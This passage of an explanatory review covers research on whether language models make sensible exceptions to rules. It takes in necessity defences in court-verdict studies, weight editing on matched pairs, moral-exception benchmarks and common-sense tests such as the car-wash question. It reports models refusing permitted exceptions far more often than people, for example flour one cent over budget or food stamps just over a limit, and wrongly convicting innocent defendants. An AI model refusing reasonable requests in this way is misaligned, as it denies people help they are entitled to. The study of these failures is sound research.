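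The false-guilty rate for justification cases reveals little about how the model handles necessity, because few of those cases involve it. Only 20 of the 431 came from the keyword "emergency evacuation", which appears to be a literal translation of the Korean legal term for necessity. Self-defence accounts for 118. The largest group, with 175 cases, rests on the broad ground that the act did not offend against social rules, and the remainder includes the victim's consent and acts done as a duty. The model wrongly convicted in 75 of the 431 cases, a rate of 17.40%, and those 75 could include all 20 necessity cases or none of them.

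A model that does well on self-defence may not do well on necessity, because the two defences usually involve different facts. Article 21 of South Korea's *Criminal Act* covers acts that prevent an impending and unjust infringement, so a self-defence case normally has an attacker, and a model can do fairly well by checking who struck first. Article 22, on necessity, requires an impending danger and reasonable grounds for the act, but no wrongdoer. In the hiker's case, nobody attacked anyone, and a blameless cabin owner bears the loss.

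In the breakdown, it is odd that a model gains as much on first-stage acquittals as in cases where the text describes an attack. Many first-stage acquittals rest on a lack of proof, which often depends on evidence that a description of the charge would not contain. Perhaps the descriptions contain hints of the court's findings, as the story of the driver and the passenger seems to, or perhaps the judgments that ended in conviction differ in style. The uniform drop would also fit a general tendency to predict fewer convictions.

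### Why matched pairs help

Lower error rates alone can't rule out such a reluctance. Suppose a model gives every defendant a guilt score and convicts anyone who scores above 50. The innocent have scores spread evenly from 60 to 90 and the guilty from 70 to 100, so the model convicts everybody. If the developers raise the threshold to 80, the model acquits two thirds of the innocent and one third of the guilty. The average of the two error rates falls from 50% to 33%, although the model assesses the facts no better than before.

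Something like this may have happened with the Korean cases. For Qwen, the average of the wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal rates was 47% with the structured prompt and 24% with the lawyer. Another method, in which several copies of the model debate the verdict, also averaged 24% but distributed the errors differently, convicting 42.95% of the innocent and acquitting only 5.34% of the guilty.

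*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by matching each innocent case to a guilty one. For example, two files on the hiker might be identical except that only one includes a storm. A model that reaches the same verdict in both has ignored the storm. It gets the pair right only if it acquits the hiker in the file with the storm and convicts in the other. A model that guesses at random gets half of the single cases right but only a quarter of the pairs, and a model that uses everything except the decisive fact gets no pairs right.

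The team built 11,478 such pairs from the 2018 Chinese collection, covering 261 charges. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removed phrases that revealed the outcome, chose a legal ground for innocence, such as self-defence, necessity or insanity, and rewrote the case to fit. For necessity, its instructions required a specific danger present at the time, a protected interest, no obviously less harmful alternative, and a direct link between the act and the danger. They did not mention weighing the harm avoided against the harm done, the part of the defence that statutes leave most open.

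After automatic checks, 12,564 pairs remained. Two master's students in criminal law read each one independently, a law professor decided the 1,492 pairs on which they disagreed, and the team discarded 1,086 in all. The decisive change concerns the offence in 35.7% of the pairs, unlawfulness in 17.8% and culpability in 46.5%. The team deliberately tried the rarer routes first, so these shares do not show how often such defences come up in court.

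The model reads the facts and a named charge and answers whether the facts establish that charge, which is a narrower task than predicting a verdict. Qwen3-8B, another small model, answered yes for both halves of roughly 600 of the 1,150 test pairs, judging from the published percentages.

### Repairs and the damage they do

Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the model's errors by changing its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. They took pairs of cases that the model already judged correctly and measured how the hidden states differed between the innocent and the guilty case. When they added this difference to the hidden states in cases where the model had wrongly convicted, its verdicts moved towards acquittal. In Qwen3-8B, adding a large enough multiple of the difference reversed between 71% and 83% of these convictions, depending on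 the legal stage and how they computed the difference.

The same push also weakened the correct conviction in the other half of the pair. When the researchers removed every part of the push that overlapped with directions affecting sound convictions, it flipped only 10% to 20% of the wrong verdicts. Most of the push's effect in favour of innocent defendants evidently came from parts that would also move this model towards acquitting guilty ones.

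Their method, PROSE, is a compromise. It finds a small push for each wrongly judged training case, tones down the overlapping part, and then changes some of the model's weights (its parameters) so that the push happens by itself. The change ΔW minimises

‖ΔW·K − T‖²/n + Σ (ωₐ/nₐ)·‖ΔW·Kₐ‖² + μ‖ΔW‖².

K holds the inputs to the edited weights in the cases to repair, and T holds the desired pushes, so the first term is small when the edit has the intended effect. Each Kₐ holds the inputs from a group of cases that the model already judged correctly, and the second term penalises any effect on them. The weights ωₐ set how much each group counts, n and nₐ adjust for the number of inputs, and the last term keeps the overall change small.

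The table compares this edit with two other methods on Qwen3-8B. The first three columns cover the test pairs in which the original model convicted the defendant in both cases. The last two cover a separate test, built from 200 Chinese cases in another collection. For that test, the researchers deleted facts from real convictions, sometimes leaving enough to establish the charge and sometimes not.

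| Method | Innocent half acquitted | Guilty half still convicted | Both correct | Convicted on insufficient facts | Acquitted on sufficient facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 63.0% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the pairs | 96.3% | 100% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 1.5% |
| Defence-lawyer role | 89.1% | 61.6% | 53.8% | 20.5% | 32.8% |
| Edited weights | 85.3% | 90.8% | 76.3% | 49.5% | 13.8% |

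The defence-lawyer role acquits nearly nine in ten of the innocent halves, but it also fails to convict in more than a third of the cases where conviction is correct. Much of its effect on these pairs is therefore a lean towards acquittal. It still does better than the edit on the last two columns combined, with about 73% of its answers correct against 68%.

The fine-tuned model scores almost perfectly on the pairs but very poorly on the second test. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the facts of 1,150 guilty cases with a single sentence stating that the defendant was accused of the charge. The original model found the charge established in 93.8% of these cases, and the fine-tuned model did so in all of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut from how they built the pairs. In many pairs, the innocent version contains an added exonerating passage,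 so a model can score well by convicting whenever it finds no such passage. A model using this shortcut could acquit a hiker whose file describes the storm in full, but it would convict one whose file contains almost no facts.

The edited model convicted on 10.3% of the bare accusations and on 86.1% of the full descriptions. To test whether the edit had merely made the model more reluctant to convict, the researchers compared it with lowering every guilt score by the same amount, set to correct the same share of wrongful convictions. The edit was clearly more selective. It overturned 8.5% of the convictions that Qwen3-8B had got right, compared with 17.5% for the uniform reduction. On GLM-4-9B, a small model from another Chinese developer, the figures were 7.1% and 24.3%.

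The edit is less selective than these figures may suggest, though. In the pairs that Qwen3-8B had got wrong, it lowered the median guilt score of the innocent half by 0.51 and that of the guilty half by 0.47. Wang and colleagues say its advantage over shifting every score by the same amount comes mainly from shifting some pairs more than others. The edited model has therefore mostly learned which kinds of case call for more doubt, and only to a small extent how to tell the two halves of a pair apart.

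For pairs that depend on a justification, the edited Qwen3-8B got both halves right 77% of the time and the edited GLM-4-9B 53%, again counting only pairs in which the original model convicted in both halves. These results also combine self-defence with necessity. On Qwen3-8B, an edit fitted only to justification pairs also corrected 64% of the culpability pairs, although insanity and youth have little in common with a storm or an attack. The model may be responding to general signs that the defendant should be exonerated rather than to the conditions of a particular defence.

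### Small models, written cases and two legal systems

Most of these results come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Some of the errors, especially verdicts that contradict the reasoning before them, are plainly those of weak models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the innocent half of each pair, and reviewers accepted 91% of the pairs that had passed the automatic checks, which suggests that stronger models handle these defences better. Writing a valid defence on request is easier than noticing one unprompted, but it still takes at least some grasp of what the defence requires. But GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still convicted most of the innocent Korean defendants even with the lawyer's help, so a moderately stronger model is not enough by itself. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026 on these acquittals.

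The dependence on cases written by a language model probably matters more. The best scores all come from innocent cases of this kind, and twice a model trained on them failed on cases from elsewhere. The failure of the models fine-tuned on matched pairs is stronger evidence, because the language and legal system stayed the same. Fine-tuning on invented exceptions can evidently teach a model to recognise invented cases rather than the exceptions themselves.

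The prompts, data and edits all follow the three-question structure used in both China and South Korea. American courts have no fixed second stage at which to look for a justification, and Jeong and Lee accept that their method would need further study there. They also defend the high rate of wrongful acquittals by arguing that a court can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction. This argument is stronger in South Korea, where prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal, than in the United States, where the rule against double jeopardy normally makes an acquittal final.

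The mix of cases in the tests is also very different from that in a real court. In the Korean data, 62% of the defendants are innocent. Suppose instead that 100 defendants in 10,000 are innocent, and that the small Qwen model with the lawyer role has the same error rates as in the test. It would acquit about 83 of the innocent and about 3,100 of the guilty, so only one acquittal in 38 would be correct. A judge could still use the model's acquittals to decide which files to re-examine, but that would be nearly a third of all files.

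## Do general language models make exceptions when people would?

The court cases tested both knowledge of criminal law and attention to the decisive fact. Cases about everyday rules require no legal knowledge. Nearly everyone knows it is wrong to jump a queue, but most people would let someone do it in a medical emergency. Researchers have given such cases to general language models, which have no special legal training, and compared their answers with those of ordinary people. They have also compared such models with federal judges.

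### Queues, neighbours and a swimming pool

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, assembled MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 vignettes from experiments in moral psychology. Sixty-six are about jumping a queue and 54 are about damaging someone else's property. The other 28 are about a rule the researchers made up, that children at a summer camp may not "cannonball" into the pool.

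For each rule, the researchers varied whether breaking it would defeat its purpose, who would gain or suffer, and by how much. In the queue vignettes, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order first, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight left in three hours go to the front. In the property vignettes, a stranger asks a man named Hank to do something to his neighbour's house. Only 3% thought Hank could break all the windows for 100 dollars, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise shoot Hank's son, a threat that makes the vignette close to a necessity case.

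The design follows a contractualist view of morality, in which the judgment of an act depends on whether the people it affects would agree to it. On this view, a rule has a purpose as well as a wording. The purpose of a queue may be to share out a service in an orderly way and treat everyone's claim as equal. Jin and colleagues describe a person who first works out what the rule is for, then asks whether breaking it is compatible with that purpose, and finally considers what else is at stake. A customer who has queued at a deli and received the wrong order can go back to the front, since making her wait again would treat her claim as weaker than other people's. The diabetic has not queued at all, so her case depends on what else is at stake. She may collapse if she has to wait, and letting her go first delays the others by a minute or two.

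People can reason this way about a rule they have only just heard of. When the camp banned cannonballs to keep water off the children's artwork, 32% of people would let a small girl jump if she made a big splash but no loud noise. When the ban was meant to prevent noise, 70% would let a child jump to escape a bee.

The models had to predict whether most people would allow the breach. Most people allowed it in 58 of the 148 vignettes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was right 64% of the time, and in almost all its errors it refused exceptions that people allowed. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule and left out the special circumstances. Another model, ALBERT, allowed every breach.

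Jin and colleagues then made InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and about gains and losses before giving a verdict. Its F1, weighted by how common "yes" and "no" answers were, rose from 54% to 64%, but its accuracy only from 64% to 66%. The published averages imply that wrong refusals fell from about 52 to 34 and wrong permissions rose from about 1 to 17. Much of the change therefore came from the model allowing breaches more often, as with the defence lawyer in the Korean cases. Models have improved so much since 2022 that these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

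### One cent over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) had models decide cases themselves rather than predict what other people would allow. The models took the role of the person who applies the rule, such as a loan officer or a customer service agent. The study used ten scenarios with six versions each, and most of the versions differed in how far the case departed from the policy. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States also answered the scenarios. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people answered each version.

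In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92.3% would buy it. Similarly, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead, and 79.1% would immediately give food stamps to a family whose monthly income was a dollar over the limit. People were less willing to make an exception when a limit was exceeded by more. When a pizza chain delivers only within ten miles, 59.6% would accept an order from 0.01 miles beyond that limit, but only 9.4% would accept one from 15 miles beyond it.

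The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mostly refused, whether the breach was large or tiny. With each company's models taken together, OpenAI's refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

The models were most flexible about the red light and about returned shirts. Of the ten scenarios, the red light is the closest to necessity, so the refusals over flour and pizza may make these models seem more rigid than they would be in an emergency. Some of the refusals are also debatable. The shirt company takes back only shirts in their original condition, and one customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. The model o1 refused the return because the shirt was "not being presented in its original condition", while 72.7% of people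 would accept it. A shirt that arrived torn is arguably in its original condition, so a person could accept it without making an exception.

Scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. For *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) wrote 20 conflicts between a rule and its evident purpose and decided in advance what a sensible person would do in each. GPT-4o, one of the strictest models in the larger study, gave his answer in 16 of them without special instructions. It did so in 19 when prompted to separate the user's goal from the rule and decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and in 15 when prompted to think step by step. These differences amount to a few cases labelled by one person, so they are much weaker evidence than 303 people's answers, but the results show that the same model can look rigid or sensible depending on the questions.

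### Ethical theories and human explanations

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of making the models more flexible. First they told the models to use a particular ethical theory, but the models mostly still refused and justified the refusal in the theory's terms. Under consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour because going a cent over budget might upset the friend. Under virtue ethics, it refused because buying the flour would be "a minor breach of integrity". The consequentialist answer does compare outcomes, as the theory requires, but it misjudges them, because a friend with no flour for the cake would surely be more upset than one who had paid an extra cent.

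Asking for explicit reasoning steps brought models' refusal rates slightly closer to people's. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between the two rates, averaged over every version of each scenario, fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on people's answers worked much better. Some models received only "yes" or "no", while others received answers that also gave people's reasons and averaged about 18 words. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

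| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For the bottom row, the researchers trained each model on one scenario and tested it on the other nine. After a model was trained only on people's answers about flour, for example, its answers about loans and late essays also became more like people's. With the invented acquittals, by contrast, training on one set of cases carried over badly to others.

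DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, since the model learned more from 50 answers with reasons than from 303 without. Gemini, however, did slightly better without reasons. OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for several scenarios, so the GPT-4o figures come from four scenarios for yes-or-no answers and five for answers with reasons. Oddly, Gemini came closer to people on scenarios it had not trained on than on those it had.

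A model that refuses nearly everything will also move closer to people's refusal rates if it refuses less often. Suppose people refuse the six versions of a scenario 90, 70, 60, 50, 30 and 10% of the time (these numbers are invented). A model that always refuses differs from people by an average of 48 percentage points, while one that decides by coin flip differs by 22, even though its answers don't depend on the case.

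The researchers tested for this by comparing the model's refusals at each level of severity with people's refusals at the same or a different level, using all 720 possible orders of the levels. The correct order gave the closest match for both groups of fine-tuned models, so the models had learned something about severity. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning about severity and how much came from refusing less overall.

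The people in the study were not professionals, and the researchers accept that specialists may follow policy more closely. A loan officer who might lose her job over a bad loan could well be stricter than someone imagining the job for an online survey. The yes-or-no format also ruled out ringing the friend, the obvious solution to the flour problem.

### Newer models and the same policy

Those 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. Two studies that include GPT-5 suggest that strictness varies widely between models from different developers, although neither covers emergencies.

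In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's return policy, which allows people to return many items in "unused" condition without defining that for each product. They wrote 40 return requests that the policy does not clearly decide, and had a language model play ten different customers making each request. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two open models, whose weights anyone can download (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.6), acted as the service agent. The models often resolved the same request differently, and each model's decisions matched one another more than they matched the other models' decisions. Two people who listed the acceptable outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially, so a difference between models here is not in itself an error.

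The differences were even wider in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, which put a standard problem from contract law to five models. In the problem, a seller can earn more by breaking a contract and selling to someone else, and could fully compensate the first buyer. GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. This case has little in common with breaking a window to survive, but the results make it unsafe to say that language models in general are rigid, or to infer from one developer's model how another's will treat a rule.

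### Federal judges and a sympathetic defendant

Posner and Saran compared language models with professional judges in two experiments. The first, in which judges favoured a sympathetic defendant without saying so, used a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). There were four versions of the materials, which portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and had the lower court either follow precedent or depart from it.

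Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a case that an earlier team had already given to 31 American federal judges and to law students. They found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as had been true of the students. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not, though only about eight judges saw each of the four versions of the case.

The second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a simpler legal question that 61 federal judges had answered in an earlier study. A driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is injured in an accident, and the task is to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule,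 such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves more to the judge.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did not. However, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the paper defines an error as any departure from the law and adds that such departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness". A judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives. A commenter there objected that federal judges usually leave such technical questions to their clerks, so the comparison tested them on work they rarely do. Another wondered whether GPT-5's training data included the original study.

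Sympathy has no legal bearing on whether Kansas law applies to the injured passenger's case or whether the war criminal's conviction should be overturned. A model that ignores sympathy in these cases is following the law, even if many people would like a judge to do otherwise. The hiker's case is different because, where the law recognises necessity, the judge must consider the storm. In Tennessee, a judge who strictly followed the law would have to acquit the hiker if the statute's conditions were met, even if the judge disliked him.

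These experiments therefore don't show that language models miss valid defences. Strictness would harm the hiker only if the law gave him no defence and he had to rely on a judge being willing to stretch the law. The perfect scores also don't show that GPT-5 would apply necessity well, because choosing between Kansas and Nebraska doesn't involve weighing harms, which is most of the necessity test.

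### Real cases and three possible judgments

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested newer models on cases where circumstances did matter legally. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage, and used 128 of them for evaluation. Models received the evidence, the background, possible statutes and comparable precedents. They had to name the charge, the kind of outcome and the sentence, and give their reasons.

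Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. The first sets out what the court decided. The second is rigid and applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances. The third is ungrounded and draws on the story but relies on legal grounds that the record does not support. If a court had acquitted the hiker because of the storm, the rigid judgment might convict him of burglary, and the ungrounded one might give him a small fine because he seemed a decent man.

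The researchers then measured which of the three outcomes was closest to the model's. The distance between two judgments J and J′ is

ρ(J, J′) = λ₁·D + λ₂·|log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)| / log(1 + s_max),

where D is 1 if the kinds of outcome differ and 0 if they match, s and s′ are the two sentences, s_max is the longest sentence in the data, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. Because of the logarithms, the difference between one year and two counts for more than the difference between ten and eleven.

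The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of cases, out of 128.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 44 | 26 | 58 |

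GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's own judgment in 93.75% of cases. Tu and colleagues conclude that when commercial models miss, they fall back on the statute's default outcome, while open models argue from unsupported grounds. For GPT-5.6, the evidence for this is eight misses. If both kinds of miss were equally likely, a split of seven to one or more uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 7% of the time. The evidence from all four commercial models together is firmer, with 39 misses that fell back on the default and 14 that argued from unsupported grounds, though several models may have missed the same cases.

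The counts also show that no commercial model returned the rigid outcome more often than any open model did. The commercial models made fewer errors of both kinds, but the drop was larger for ungrounded errors, so rigid errors make up a larger share of their errors. On this evidence, GPT-5.6 would be the best choice for judging the hiker, despite its lean toward rigid errors.

"Arguing from unsupported grounds" also goes beyond what the researchers measured, because they scored only outcomes, not arguments. A model that acquitted the hiker for being a decent man would count as agreeing with the court. Tu and colleagues do not give separate results for necessity or any other defence, so a high score could come mostly from cases where the circumstances affected only the length of the sentence.

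Since the recordings are public, the models' training data may well have included news reports and court documents about the cases. Tu and colleagues replaced the participants' names, withheld the outcomes and blocked internet searches, but a model could still recognise a well-known case from its facts, and they report no test for this. GPT-5.6 matched the court's sentence exactly in 109 of the 128 cases, which is surprisingly precise given that courts can usually choose from a range of sentences. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data, so memory could explain part of their advantage over the small open ones.

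Another result makes memory a less likely explanation for most of the gap. When the researchers put Qwen3.8-27B inside a system of several agents that established each element of the offence before judging, it came closest to the court in 109 cases instead of 70, and its exactly correct sentences rose from 37 to 90. The researchers had not changed the model's weights, so it had no new memories of the cases, although the system did use lessons from other cases in the same collection. The materials a model receives apparently contain much of what it needs to reach the court's result. Cases decided after the models' training ended would provide a cleaner test.

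### When strictness is a virtue

People who want to automate decisions often present strict rule-following as an advantage. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise their AI arbitrator, Arbitrus, as predictable, efficient and cheap, at a flat $10,000 per dispute instead of $100,000. They are selling the product, but companies do benefit from knowing how their contracts will be interpreted in a dispute, and an arbitrator who departs from the terms to help one side does so at the other's expense.

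Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment, because it lets irrelevant things affect the result. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the order of the evidence can sway even professional judges. One commenter on Hacker News argued that leniency goes mostly to defendants who can pay for a lawyer to ask for it. If that is right, a judge who never makes exceptions would at least treat rich and poor burglars alike. None of this shows how often people depart from rules for good reasons.

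There is also a case for refusing the pizza order. If the shop delivers to a customer 10.01 miles away, a customer at 10.02 miles can ask for the same exception, and the limit will gradually lose its effect. About 40% of the people in that study refused the order from just outside the radius, so even the people used as the standard disagreed.

These arguments assume that the machine is consistent, and the evidence for that is mixed. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent about Kansas and Nebraska. But Borkakoty and colleagues found that extraverted and neurotic customers got better results than agreeable ones in the return requests, although the policy gives no weight to personality. And if one model advises breaking a contract every time and another almost never, people can predict the result only if they know which model will decide. Replacing the model may also change the answer, even if the rule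 stays the same.

The argument for equity starts from the limits of rules. Legal scholars Eric Alston and William Lehr identify three kinds of case that existing law does not settle, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). In the first, social or technological change produces facts the law was not designed for. In the second, the facts are clear but the legal standard is too imprecise to settle whether they meet it. In the third, the judge must weigh things that have no common measure, as Lord Coleridge said of lives in *Dudley and Stephens*. Alston and Lehr think computation cannot replace judgment in these cases, because people contest and keep renegotiating the values behind the law. Nathalie Smuha, another legal scholar, argues that good judging takes certain inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, according to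 Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026).

In his lecture, Posner also treated the models' consistency as a possible weakness. Law students apply the law in the same rigid way, and he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison supports his concern only if experience leads judges to depart from the rules and makes them better at judging. A Washington Post article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the result shows the fallibility of human judges, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both.

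Both sides can accept that strictness suits some rules better than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that it may be preferable where an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. Strictness is also easier to defend when someone else can grant the exception, as a manager can for a pizza order, and when a wrong refusal does little harm. It suits the necessity defense poorly because the legal test requires comparing harms, and a judge who refused to compare them would be failing to apply the law.

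### The right verdict without the right rationale

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a model would be undesirable as a judge however good the technology became. Even if it reached a good judge's verdicts, including the exceptions, it would predict them from correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, a verdict needs the right rationale as well as the right outcome.

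A model might acquit the hiker only because his file has a long passage about the weather, while a judge would acquit him because he might have died outside. Only the judge's reason bears on whether the hiker deserved to go free. Matched pairs of cases can expose many such shortcuts, but they cannot answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, which would apply even to a model that got every pair right.

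Human judges, such as those in the war crimes experiment, may not meet the argument's standard either. A defender can reply that courts at least expect judges to decide for the reasons they give, and that a higher court can reverse a judge whose reasons are bad. It is also uncertain whether "correlations" fairly describes what current models do. Evidence that their verdicts follow a rule's purpose as well as its wording suggests that they represent more than syntax, but a critic could say that this is only a subtler correlation.

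A language model's written explanation does not establish why it made a decision. In his lecture, as reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that language models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". The same doubt remains after models are fine-tuned on human reasons. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models' explanations were almost identical to people's on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The fine-tuned GPT-4o bought the flour and wrote that it was "only a penny more". A person would give that reason, and the model had learned to write it from people's answers.

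## Do language models have the common sense that exceptions need?

The questions about flour, pizza and red lights explicitly included the unusual circumstance. But a police report on the hiker may mention the snow and not the danger of a night outside, in which case a language model can make the exception only if it infers the danger unprompted.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, met this difficulty when he tried to write everyday knowledge as rules of logic. The qualification problem, as he called it, is that nobody can list all the conditions under which a rule holds. In one of his examples, a person can cross a river in a rowing boat if the boat has oars. But the oars must also be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and the boat must not leak. However long the list becomes, someone can think of another condition. People manage without the list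 by assuming that the boat will work until they notice something wrong with it.

Hart made much the same point about legal rules. A program with written exceptions for fire and flood would still convict a hiker who broke in to escape a blizzard. Adding blizzards to the list would not help a hiker escaping chlorine gas. A language model doesn't need the list, but it still needs to pick out the one condition that matters in the case before it.

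An early test of this ability was the Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out in 2012. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The designers hoped that a program would have to know something about trophies and suitcases to answer both versions correctly. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% of its questions right. By 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar questions were scoring about 90%. Davis, Morgenstern and other researchers later concluded that programs had beaten the test without acquiring the common sense it was meant to detect.

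### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. The question has since become a standard example.

For most errands that would be good advice, because only the person has to get there and walking 50 metres is easier than starting a car. Here the car has to get there too. This isn't in the question, and neither is the car's location, but people assume the car is parked at home. The usual rule about short distances fails because of an unstated fact, as a rule does in a case that calls for an exception.

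Wunderlich ran the *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that sells access to language models, and asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking.

The question is also harder for people than its popularity suggests. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers, 71.5% chose "drive", and only seven of the models chose it more often. Some people may have clicked without reading the question. But if everyone who read it got it right, 57% of the participants must have clicked at random, so some people who read it probably got it wrong.

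*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 39.7% (GPT-4o) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which has the model reason at length before answering). Questions of the car wash type were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40% on them. Extended thinking added only about three percentage points overall and lowered scores in some categories.

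The category results are weak evidence, however. Each category has only five questions, and Tang describes ten runs of every question, but the paper also gives 300 responses per model, which is three runs. One category's score fell by 26.7 points with extended thinking, which would be four answers out of fifteen if each question was run three times. Tang had no formal human baseline, so the claim that any adult would find the questions trivial is untested, and the car wash result gives some reason to doubt it.

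### Having the knowledge and applying it

If a model's output is that someone should walk to a car wash to get their car washed, the model might lack the fact that the car has to be there, or it might have that fact and fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by asking models for the missing fact both inside a task and on its own.

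The paper's 1,145 items describe impossible tasks, although its title suggests choices between walking and driving. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. To answer correctly, a model must point out that the sand will run out of the funnel, and stop there. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 54.8% of the items correctly, and eight models answered fewer than 30% correctly. The models did worse on items that contained more numbers.

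Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by whether the model mentioned the problem. DeepSeek-R1 carried out the task without objection in 59.7% of items. In another 16.1%, it noted the problem early but did the calculation anyway. The researchers took failures of this second kind from four models and asked each model about the relevant fact alone, without the calculation task. The models answered correctly in 90 to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it.

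The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it covered only cases in which the model had already recognised the problem, so its knowledge was hardly in doubt. For DeepSeek-R1, this excluded the 59.7% of items where the model raised no objection and might have lacked the knowledge. Every fact in the probe also concerned something impossible, so a model inclined to answer "impossible" would have done well even without knowing the facts.

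Another experiment by Wu and colleagues is more informative about the silent failures. They added an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task, without mentioning funnels or any other particular obstacle. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of items with no objection fell from 43.0% to 5.0%, and correct answers rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. The model must have had most of the relevant knowledge, unless the instruction just made it more likely to object to any task. The test can't rule that out because it contains no feasible tasks.

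It is also debatable whether calculating after an objection is always a failure. Someone who learns that the funnel won't work may still want to know that moving 300 kilograms in loads of 8 takes 38 trips, because that is also true with a bucket.

### Prompts that fixed the car wash question

Two small studies looked for an instruction that would make a model use what it knows. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model was never right without extra instructions. It was right 6 times when the prompt described the user's car and said that it was parked in the driveway, and 17 times when the prompt instead made the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order.

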